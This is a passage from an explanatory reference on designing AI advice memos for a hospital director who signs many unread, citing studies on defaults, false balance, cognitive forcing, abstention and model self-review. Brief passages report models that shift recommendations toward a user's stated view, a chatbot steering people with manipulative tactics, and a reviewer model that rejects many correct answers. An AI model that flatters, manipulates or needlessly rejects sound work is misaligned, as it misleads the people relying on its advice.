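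The first sentence states what the hospital stands to lose. The second gives the head of equipment's objection. The director is less likely to treat a real person's objection as a formality, and may know whether that person tends to worry too much. The third gives the director something to ask for before signing, and asking takes less time than working through the rest of the memo.

Facts the reader can check seem more useful than further argument. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which an AI's explanations increased people's reliance on it, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers. It also reviews work showing that making checking easier or more rewarding can reduce overreliance. The advisor should therefore attach the maker's notice ending support for its last model, so that the director can confirm the claim in a few seconds.

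The advisor must not invent a dissenter. If it asked the head of equipment and the finance office and both preferred three years, it should say so, because their agreement is useful information too. Inventing an opponent would be lying, and the director would probably find out the first time they called someone about the recommendation.

### Where an opposing case does harm

Two arguments of equal length can make a clear decision look like a close one. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this effect, called *false balance*, in 2016 using economists' opinions. All participants saw how many economists took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments had more trouble telling the issues on which economists largely agreed from those on which they were divided. An advisor therefore can't fully prevent false balance by printing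 its confidence, such as "85%", above two equally persuasive paragraphs.

The earlier model of a memo's value, with its $10,000 gain and $100,000 loss, allows a rough estimate of the effect of opposing cases. Suppose that advice is right 95% of the time. If opposing cases lead the director to stop one more in every hundred wrong recommendations, the hospital gains an average of $50 per memo. If they also lead the director to stop one more in every hundred right ones, the hospital loses an average of $95 per memo from those extra rejections.

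| Advice is right | Extra points of wrong advice the director must stop to make up for each extra point of right advice stopped |
|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 1.9 |
| 98% of the time | 4.9 |
| 99% of the time | 9.9 |

The more often an advisor is right, the more selective it has to be about raising objections to its own recommendations. If it is right 99% of the time, attaching a vivid objection to every memo would probably do more harm than good.

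An advisor who keeps to one objection adds little to the reading time. The strong version above takes about ten seconds to read, and if the memo already opens with the risk of withdrawal, the advisor can drop the first of its three sentences. Forty such passages would still take almost seven of the director's 120 minutes, and the repetition could make the director less likely to heed any one of them, as repeated reminders did with clinicians.

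A token objection may be worse than none. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire showed that people who read weak attacks on a belief, together with replies to them, held the belief more firmly when they later met a stronger attack. He compared this to vaccination. The weak version of the pump objection likewise raises a mild doubt and then answers it in a sentence that begins with "However". A director who had read it might hear the sales representative's warning a week later and think the memo had already dealt with it. The strong version avoids this by ending with a question that only new information can answer.

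The advisor still has to answer the objection by explaining why it recommends three years anyway. It can do this without dismissing the objection by stating the chance of withdrawal at which it would change its recommendation, here 20%.

### When to leave it out

If the chance of withdrawal were 1%, yearly renewal would be the better choice only if the director had new evidence that was about 24 times as likely to appear if a withdrawal was planned as if it wasn't. The director is unlikely to have such evidence unless the maker has announced a withdrawal. At 1%, then, the memo should give the recommendation and its reasons without a paragraph arguing the other side.

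As with flags, the advisor should leave out an objection it can settle itself. It can also skip the opposing case for small purchases the hospital could easily reverse, since a wrong decision there matters less than the director's time. If the only objections it can find would apply to any contract, it should not include them just to fill a space in a template.

Even if the director won't read the opposing case, the advisor can still work out the best argument for one year before it settles on three. That argument can lead the advisor to ask whether the maker will promise three years of support. If the maker refuses, the advisor may recommend something else.

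## Leaving the choice open instead of preselecting an option

One click on "approve" buys the three-year contract, however good the objection in the pump memo is. The hospital could instead have the memo list both contracts with neither preselected. The director would then have to pick one, but could still do so without reading the memo.

### How a default works

A default can influence a decision in three ways. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it, people may take it as advice from whoever designed the form, and it can become the reference point for judging the other options. For example, yearly renewal looks like giving up a $180,000 saving if the form preselects three years, while the long contract looks like giving up the freedom to leave if the form preselects one year.

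*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out form with an opt-in form. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely. Forty-six datasets showed a statistically significant increase, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a decrease.

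Defaults had larger effects when they looked like an endorsement or the status quo, but not when they saved people more effort. But few of the studies made switching difficult, so they can't show what happens when approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification.

The true average may be smaller because journals prefer to publish positive results. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large collection of studies of nudges (changes in how a choice is presented). Correcting for this bias reduced their average effect for the group that includes defaults from 0.58 to 0.12 or 0.23, depending on the method, and they couldn't rule out zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide many real effects, since the correction models imply large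 differences between studies. With so much variation, the hospital can't predict the effect of its own form from these averages.

Time pressure may matter more to a busy signer. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, asked people whether they would give ten cents they had just earned to charity. The form preselected either giving the money or keeping it. Some people had two seconds to decide, and others had as long as they liked. Pooling all their experiments gave these estimates:

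| Time to decide | Gave when the form preselected giving | Gave when the form preselected keeping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| Longer | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

In two of the experiments, people with unlimited time took only about six seconds on average, so a little thought was enough to weaken the default's effect. But they had already read about the charity on an earlier page, whereas a director opening the pump memo knows much less about the choice. The two-second limit may also have been too short for some people to change the selection. If so, they kept the default because they ran out of time, much as happens when a director approves a memo unread.

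White and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on organ donation forms. When donating was the default, 82% of people agreed to donate, and when not donating was the default, 42% did. When the form had no default and people had to choose, 79% agreed. Many of the people given the opt-in form would apparently have agreed to donate if they had been asked to choose.

### Four ways to present the contract

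A memo can recommend one contract without making it the default, or make it the default without recommending it.

| Format | What the pump memo shows | What a director who doesn't read will get |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Three years, with a button to approve it | Three years |
| Ranked list | Three years first, then one year | Probably three years |
| Unranked list | Both contracts, with neither marked as better | Whichever contract the director happens to click |
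| Evidence only | Prices and the maker's record, with a blank space for the decision | Nothing, until the director enters a decision |

Preselecting an option turns a list back into a default. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises putting the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it in advance so that people can finish "without reading through every option". This is reasonable for choosing a song, but for a $1.2 million contract it recreates the one-click approval that the list was supposed to replace.

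The order of options can steer people even if the form preselects none of them. In a 2007 eye-tracking experiment, students using Google favoured links near the top of the page even when the researchers had secretly moved less relevant ones there. An advisor could shuffle its options, but then a director who always clicked the first one would be choosing at random.

The mix of options also affects what people choose. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 US physicians two patient cases. In each, the physicians could keep the current plan or switch to one that added or substituted an anti-inflammatory drug. They switched in 44% of decisions when they were offered one such drug and in 62% when they were offered two or more. In an influential older experiment, a second alternative instead made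 physicians more likely to keep the current plan.

In the back pain case, 30.5% of physicians switched when they saw one alternative, compared with 55%, 59% and 55% when they saw two, three and four. Random picking would have produced a steady rise from 50% to 80%, so it doesn't explain the pattern. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians mentally group similar options, and that a group with more entries can look like an implied recommendation. They also cite an experiment in which physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when the form grouped those treatments on one line and listed the preferred ones separately.

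A pump memo that listed contracts of one, two and three years might push the director towards a long one, because two of the three options are long. Listing "one year" and "two or three years" would offer the same contracts with less of a push.

### Three formats for sepsis advice

The most direct comparison of formats comes from intensive care. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that advises doctors on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The system finds 100 similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' decisions,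 but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

The researchers then recruited 228 US critical care physicians and wrote six complex cases. Each physician made treatment decisions for four to six of the cases, choosing from 14 to 16 possible treatments, and saw AI advice on all but one. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats. Five sepsis experts had already scored every treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top score for that case.

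| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI advice | 47.1% | |

Only the difference between one recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Chance could explain the recommendation's lead over options to consider (p = 0.14) and over no advice (p = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't prove that any format beats working without AI. The researchers had planned to analyse the experts' full seven-point scores but switched to the simpler measure. Under the original plan, the one significant difference only just stayed significant (p = 0.049).

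Even so, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that looser advice leads to better decisions. Physicians who saw a single, often poor recommendation did much better than they would have by simply following it. The researchers had expected the two open formats to protect physicians from bad advice, because those formats leave more room for judgment.

The researchers attribute this to *advice adaptation*, which means changing part of a recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. A physician might, for example, accept the AI's advice on fluids but change the vasopressor. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and checked how close each choice was to the AI's. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of choices were one step away from it, compared with 25.5% among unaided physicians. When it was good, only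 21.3% were one step away, compared with 48.7% among unaided physicians. After poor advice, the neighbouring treatments were also far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones.

The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and the rise from 25.5% to 38.8% could be chance (p = 0.09). The difference between good and poor advice was much clearer (p < 0.001). However, poor advice still influenced physicians. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

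Physicians showed less sign of adapting when they used the open formats. Those who saw options to consider moved towards the listed treatments whether these were good or bad. One complained, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." When the AI wrongly listed good treatments as ones to avoid, physicians chose them only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI. The researchers suspect that a single recommendation took less effort to understand and left physicians more attention for the patient.

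These physicians read the cases, taking a median of 106 seconds on each. That is less than the director's three minutes, but they were specialists deciding a handful of cases rather than forty. A director who signs without reading is closer to the last column of the table. With one recommendation, physicians who thought about the case were right 56.3% of the time, while someone who approved everything would have been right 31.8% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose cases that were hard for the AI, so the gap would be smaller with an advisor that was usually right.

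A smaller experiment under stricter time limits also gives some support to including a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 medical providers decided whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They made better decisions with a summary of the patient's condition and a recommendation than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80), even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. A summary alone made no clear difference compared with no AI (odds ratio 1.26), but there was also no clear difference between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the provider had answered and moved on before it appeared.

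### How much evidence people demand

A recommendation can change how people judge evidence even if they make no more mistakes overall. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested this with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether some of the words in each set of 16 shared a given theme. One group had no AI. Three groups saw an AI's answer, either alone, with an explanation or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore evidence but saw no answer, much as in Miller's proposal for evaluative AI. The AI was right 70% of the time.

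Benk and Miller measured two things separately. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a person can tell cases where the theme is present from cases where it is absent. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence the person needs before saying that it is present. The formulas are

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of real themes the person accepts. F is the false alarm rate, the share of false themes the person accepts. Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better judgment. A lower c means the person says yes more readily.

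For the director, a hit is signing a good memo and a false alarm is signing a bad one. The table compares two directors using the earlier model of a memo's value. In that model, the advice is right 95% of the time, good advice gains $10,000 and bad advice loses $100,000.

| | Signs good memos | Signs bad memos | d′ | c | Value per memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient director | 95% | 50% | 1.6 | −0.82 | $6,525 |
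| Strict director | 80% | 21% | 1.6 | −0.02 | $6,550 |

The two directors are equally good at telling good memos from bad ones, and they are worth almost the same to the hospital. But the lenient one lets through more than twice as many bad memos. If the advisor's accuracy fell to 90%, the strict director would be worth $5,100 per memo and the lenient one $3,550. A hospital that measured only overall results might not notice the difference until the advisor got worse.

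Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation demanded less evidence. Their criterion, which measures how much evidence they demanded, was lower than that of people without AI by 0.19 with a bare recommendation, 0.34 with an added explanation and 0.21 with tools for exploring alternatives. The evidence tools without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which could be chance. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their criterion.

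"Hidden bias" may be too strong a name for this shift. The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say a theme was present, and a recommendation moved them closer to neutral. That could be an improvement if missing a theme is as bad as inventing one. For the director, a bad approval loses ten times what a good one gains, so it is more worrying if a recommendation leads her to demand less evidence.

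Exploring the evidence without a recommendation also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation. If the director's reading time grew in the same proportion, three minutes per memo would become about five, and forty memos would take more than three hours.

Many people nevertheless say they want this format from AI. When Wiesenfeld and Nov asked laypeople about advice on health and finance, they preferred a human expert to add a recommendation to the information, but an AI advisor to give the information alone. This is a reason to let people switch recommendations off, but it doesn't show that they would decide better without them. They were also imagining advice about their own lives, where they might welcome weighing the information themselves. In the sepsis experiment, 23 of the physicians who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what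 to do.

### How many options to show

A list is most useful when the advisor doesn't know what the signer wants. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a shopper and an AI assistant to analyse this. The shopper benefits from a product that suits them, but explaining their preferences and searching a list both take effort. Search effort grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from one option to two adds as much effort as going from two to four.

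The assistant can make up for a vague request by showing more products. If the designers can also tune how it picks them, the best policy in a complex market is to rely entirely on explaining or searching, whichever takes less effort. Nobody has tested the model on signers, but it suggests that the hospital director could tell the advisor once that the hospital prefers a steady budget, and the advisor could apply that to hundreds of contracts. A list of options would take up the director's attention every time. It also wouldn't resolve a doubt about facts, because the director can't learn from a one-year option whether the maker will withdraw the pump.

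When a list is worthwhile, the advisor can restrict it to options that are nearly as good as the best one. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game. An AI scored every possible move, and the player could choose only from moves that scored within a set distance of the best. That distance could range from zero, which left one move, to a maximum that allowed every move. The researchers used the players' results to find the best setting. With this help, people scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI playing alone.

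The hospital could apply the same rule to contracts, except that the director must remain free to reject every option on the list, unlike the players, who had to pick a permitted move. Otherwise, the advisor would be limiting an authority that the hospital gave to the director. At a 15% chance of withdrawal, the three-year contract costs $42,000 less on average than yearly renewal. The director would therefore see both contracts if the advisor listed every option within $50,000 of the best, but only the three-year contract if the limit were $40,000.

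### If the signer doesn't read the list

Leaving the choice open forces the director to pick an option, which may make some directors look at the options first. For those who still don't, the result depends on how they pick. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) includes a simple model of someone who picks at random from a list, with probability 1/n for each of n options.

Suppose, with the same figures as before, that a memo lists one good option and one bad one. If the director clicks the first option on a ranked list, the average gain is $4,500, the same as from approving a single recommendation unread. If the director picks at random from an unranked list, the average loss is $45,000, because a random pick doesn't use what the advisor knew about the options.

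Listing only close options removes most of this danger. Picking at random between the two pump contracts would cost $1.221 million on average, only $21,000 more than following the recommendation. So an unranked list is safest when the choice matters least, unless the director knows something the advisor doesn't.

Providing evidence without a recommendation is the only format that gives an inattentive director nothing to click. This delays the decision, which is useful if the delay does no harm. But if the current maintenance contract runs out in the meantime, nobody will be obliged to repair the hospital's pumps.

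### Recommending one contract and preselecting another

The hospital could keep the memo's clear recommendation of three years but preselect the safest acceptable option, one year, on the form. A director who reads the memo and agrees would need one extra click, while a director who approves without reading would renew for only one year.

If the advisor is right that the chance of withdrawal is 15%, each unread approval will cost the hospital $42,000 more on average with yearly renewal as the default than with the three-year contract. But the most the hospital can lose by having chosen the wrong contract falls from $740,000 to $180,000. Defaulting to yearly renewal also offers some protection against an overconfident advisor, because it would be $50,000 cheaper on average if the true chance of withdrawal were 25%.

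Recommending one contract and preselecting another could confuse directors who do read the form, because people often take a default as advice. They might wonder which contract the hospital wants, so the form should explain why the default differs from the recommendation. The finance committee should decide which contracts the rule covers and how much extra the hospital will pay for safety.

If all forty memos left the choice open, the director would soon learn to click the recommended option without reading, and the rule would only add a click. This habit would form more slowly if the rule applied only to large commitments that are hard to reverse. Someone also has to work out which option is safe, since refusing to renew at all would save money but leave the pumps without maintenance.

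None of the experiments described here paired a recommendation with a different default, so the hospital would need to try it on a small number of contracts first. In the pump memo, the choice would take two lines:

> I recommend three years at $1.2 million, which you can select if you agree. I have preselected one year at $460,000 to limit the loss if the maker withdraws the pump.

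## Holding back advice or asking for the signer's view first

Whichever option the form preselects, the director still reads the advisor's argument for a three-year contract before forming a view. The hospital could instead have the form ask the director to choose a contract before it shows the recommendation, or have the advisor make no recommendation on some memos.

Asking first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, or making people think before they accept advice. Medicine used such techniques before AI, including checklists and scheduled pauses that made doctors reconsider a diagnosis. The hope is that a director who has already chosen will compare the memo with that choice and look harder where the two differ.

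### The case for cognitive forcing

Much of the later research builds on an experiment with photographs of meals. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave reasons, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

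Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
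| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. The designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a delay. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could have been chance.

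Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people using the forcing designs must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient in about 67% of those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. For each percentage point by which forcing reduced the use of good advice, it reduced the use of bad advice by about three points. With the values used earlier for a memo, the hospital needs this ratio to be at least 1.9 if the advisor is right 95% of the time, and 4.9 if it is right 98% of the time. Before counting the director's time, forcing of this strength would therefore help with the less accurate advisor and do harm with the more accurate one. These ratios are rough because the drop from 72% to 67% is an estimate.

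When the AI was wrong, people did best with the forcing designs, which they also trusted and liked least and found most difficult. The dislike was mild on average, with people rating their wish to use the system often at 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the simpler ones. Still, if a hospital let directors pick their favourite form, they would probably catch fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially.

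The benefit also went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Among those above the median, overreliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

### Later trials

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) tested answering first on its own. In the trial, 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in validation, but set the AI to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

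Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and change their minds. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The groups did about equally well overall (p = 0.72), but in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the physicians who had answered first got 52% right and the others got 65%. Since there were only two possible answers, those who had answered first ended up agreeing with the AI 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the others.

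There is stronger evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm. Each group had only 24 people. The gap between the groups changed significantly across the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.09 for the last block alone. In that block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so it is hard to know what the physicians were reacting to.

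The accuracy of the physicians' unaided first answers stayed steady throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell. From the second block onwards, physicians with AI help were less accurate than these first answers, so some of those who answered first must have given up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians questioned their own judgment instead of the AI because they had heard how accurate it was. Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. Forming a view first didn't make these physicians keep it, much as Anthropic's analysts often changed sides after the agent disagreed.

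Neely doubts that a credit officer who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. Neely is probably right about attention. But an advisor for hospital purchasing is unlikely to fall from 90% accuracy to zero within forty memos, and the trial is less informative about an advisor that makes a few scattered mistakes.

Forcing also failed in psychiatry. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (n = 373) in which three forcing interventions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about the risk of violence. They worked especially poorly for people with a low need for cognition. Changing the form of the advice may reduce bias more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, clinicians and non-experts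 decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. A biased AI's recommendations made them send the police more often when the crisis involved African-American or Muslim men, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the AI supplied only descriptive flags instead of recommendations.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 150 people worked on a travel plan and a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations it was steering them towards. A plain warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures, so requiring a response had no clear benefit over the warning alone.

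A forcing question can also come after the advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people. For each of five writing tasks, participants reviewed an AI's draft and its execution plan, the list of steps it proposed to follow. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group only clicked "Proceed". The other groups had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, say what would happen if the most important step failed, or do both.

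People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who imagined a failed step accepted it most often. This was the only significant difference in overreliance, so neither question was clearly better than the "Proceed" button. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but their further analysis partly contradicts this. After accounting for differences between people and tasks, they found that the odds of correctly judging whether the work contained an error were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the "Proceed" group (odds ratio 0.45). Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, although the pair didn't measurably reduce overreliance.

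*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a recent paper, reports a positive result. In two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that showing the complete solution worked even better. People can check a path or a spelling for themselves once they see it, which they can't do with a forecast about the pump's maker.

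These trials give the hospital little reason to require signers to answer before seeing the advice on every memo. Doing so sometimes makes people resist wrong advice, but none of the trials of answering first showed better decisions overall.

### What forty first answers would take

At 30 seconds each, forty first answers would take 20 of the director's 120 minutes, leaving two and a half minutes for each memo instead of three. Thirty seconds is optimistic, because the director has to learn what a contract is about before giving a first answer. The critical care physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, and at that pace forty first answers would take about 71 minutes.

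The director might also answer as carelessly as they approve. Clicking "three years" takes no more thought than clicking "approve", and the director has the same reasons to hurry, since there are thirty-nine other memos, most of the advice is right, and nobody checks the answer. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits because, on more than 55% of the questions, they had chosen to replace an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. These participants were paid, the task took about 15 minutes, and the best performer got a bonus. The published results therefore describe people who were at least trying, and the hospital has no similar way to screen out a careless director.

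A careless first answer can be worse than none. If the form keeps that answer selected and the director clicks through, they will approve their own guess instead of the advisor's recommendation, and the file will appear to contain an independent judgment. After a few weeks, the director may start entering whatever the advisor usually recommends.

Some models agree with their users too readily, so an advisor might also move its recommendation towards the director's first answer. Their agreement would then look like confirmation but be weak evidence that the recommendation is right. To prevent this, the advisor should settle its recommendation before it sees the director's answer and change it only if the director supplies a new fact.

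Asking for the fact itself would often be better. Before showing the pump memo, the form could include the question "Have you heard anything about the maker's plans for this pump?" The draft memo earlier in this reference includes much the same question, but only after recommending a three-year contract. If the question comes first, the director can answer it before the argument for the long contract can make the sales representative's remark seem unimportant. The director could still click "no" without thinking, but would have no recommendation to copy.

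This kind of question is worth asking when the director may know something that isn't in the file and the commitment is large and hard to reverse. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the maker will withdraw the pump, and a 20% chance that the director would have heard about it. If the director wouldn't otherwise have mentioned it, asking saves an average of $22,200 (0.15 × 0.2 × $740,000). Even if the chance that the director had heard were only 1%, asking would save an average of $1,110, which is worth 30 seconds. For a small order that the hospital can send back, asking would save almost nothing. Asking about only the two largest commitments each day would take about a minute.

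### Giving no advice on some memos

*Abstention* means the advisor declines to give advice on a particular case. Unlike asking for the director's answer first, abstention can prevent a bad decision even when the director reads nothing, because there is no recommendation to approve.

The value of abstaining depends on choosing the right cases. In the earlier example, 40% of the flagged memos were wrong. Approving one of them unread would lose $34,000 on average (0.6 × $10,000 − 0.4 × $100,000), so the hospital would do far better if the advisor made no recommendation on those memos. If only 8% were wrong, as with the weaker flags, approving one unread would gain $1,200 on average, and abstaining would forgo that gain.

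When an advisor is sometimes silent, people may also treat its other advice differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, which analysed data from 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's message and could change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

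The AI gave one group advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the eight decisions it displayed only "No advice available." Both groups received advice under the same rules on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| How people rated their own financial skill | Accepted advice from an AI that always advised | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes abstained |
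|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Holding back advice had a significantly more positive effect on people who saw themselves as experts than on the others (p = 0.016). The fall among the others could have been due to chance. People's reactions depended on how skilled they believed they were, and their actual accuracy didn't predict how they reacted.

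The AI abstained at random, and all the advice it gave was correct, so the self-rated experts were reacting to the advisor's occasional silence and not to better advice. In a real system, abstention could also remove some of the bad advice. But the experiment contained no wrong advice, so we can't tell whether these more receptive people would have accepted wrong advice too.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to *cognitive burden*, the mental effort of repeatedly comparing an AI's recommendations with one's own judgment. Confident people may find this tiring because the advice keeps challenging views they hold firmly, so occasionally withholding it gives them a rest. Less confident people find the decisions themselves difficult, which withholding advice doesn't change. The burden ratings fit this account, falling from 2.64 to 2.14 on a five-point scale among self-rated experts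 and staying at 2.81 among the others.

But lower burden explains only a small part of the result. Acceptance among self-rated experts rose by about 15 percentage points, and the researchers estimate that lower burden accounted for 2.3 of them. They also measured burden after the decisions, so people may have found the task less tiring because they had accepted more advice.

Abstention seems to have stopped confident people from losing interest in the advice. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, those with the constant advisor accepted its correction 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those with the selective advisor accepted 61% early on and 67% later. The researchers looked for signs that the constant advisor's extra disagreements had caused the decline and found none. These disagreements, which could have annoyed people, came on two decisions where it recommended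 the other good option even to people who had already chosen well.

A director who approves nearly everything can hardly become more receptive. The result matters more for a confident director who has begun to dismiss sound advice. Even then, if abstention made that director accept more recommendations, good and bad alike, the hospital would gain only if the advisor was right more than about 91% of the time.

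Abstention also gives the director more work, since someone still has to make the decision. If the advisor abstained on four of the forty memos and the director spent two minutes on each of the others, the director would have 12 minutes left for each of the four. That may be enough for a director who knows the equipment, but one who doesn't may feel abandoned and could guess.

"No advice available" is a poor message for either of them, because it doesn't explain what is missing. The advisor should give its reason for abstaining and say what would allow it to make a recommendation. If the current pump contract still has some months to run, the advisor could write:

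> I am not recommending a contract yet. The maker has not confirmed that it will support this pump for three years, and its answer would settle the choice. I have asked for a reply by Friday. The hospital's current contract covers the pumps until the end of June.

If the maker doesn't reply in time, the advisor should send the original memo.

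## Reducing the harm when nobody reads

The wording of a memo makes no difference if the director signs without opening it. The advisor can still make its recommendation more likely to be right and a wrong one less harmful. It can also send fewer memos, so that each is more likely to be read.

### Checking its own work

In the earlier model, checks that raised accuracy from 95% to 98% were worth $3,300 per unread memo. An advisor probably can't achieve that gain by rereading what it wrote. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had a small Google model answer 100 olympiad maths problems. A reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the model revised the rejected ones once.

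| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 52 |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58 |
| A mid-sized model from another developer | 56% | 2% | 64 |
| A much weaker model | 4% | 0% | 52 |

The same model's gain of six answers could be due to chance (p = 0.146). The model caught most of the errors but also rejected a third of the right answers. The weak reviewer doubled the computation without changing any final answers.

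Mistaken rejections matter more when most of the advice is right. Suppose the hospital drops every memo that a reviewer rejects, and that good advice gains $10,000 while bad advice loses $100,000. If the advisor is right 95% of the time, a reviewer with the same model's rejection rates adds an average of $925 per unread memo, and one with the other developer's rates adds $2,610. If the advisor is right 98% of the time, the same model's rates lose $1,730 per memo, while the other developer's still add $924. The rejection rates come from maths problems rather than contracts, so these figures only illustrate how quickly an overcautious reviewer starts to lose money as the advisor improves.

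The most useful checks compare the memo with an outside source, such as the current price list or an answer from the maker. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that without a specification, even a reviewer from another developer can only check code against code. Checks against outside sources take some computing and perhaps a few days' wait, and they fail if the price list is wrong or only the sales representative knows the maker's plans.

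### Getting a second check

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote them found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by an OpenAI model raised this to 56.7%. That wasn't significantly more than two reviews by the OpenAI model found, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another developer did no better than the original model.

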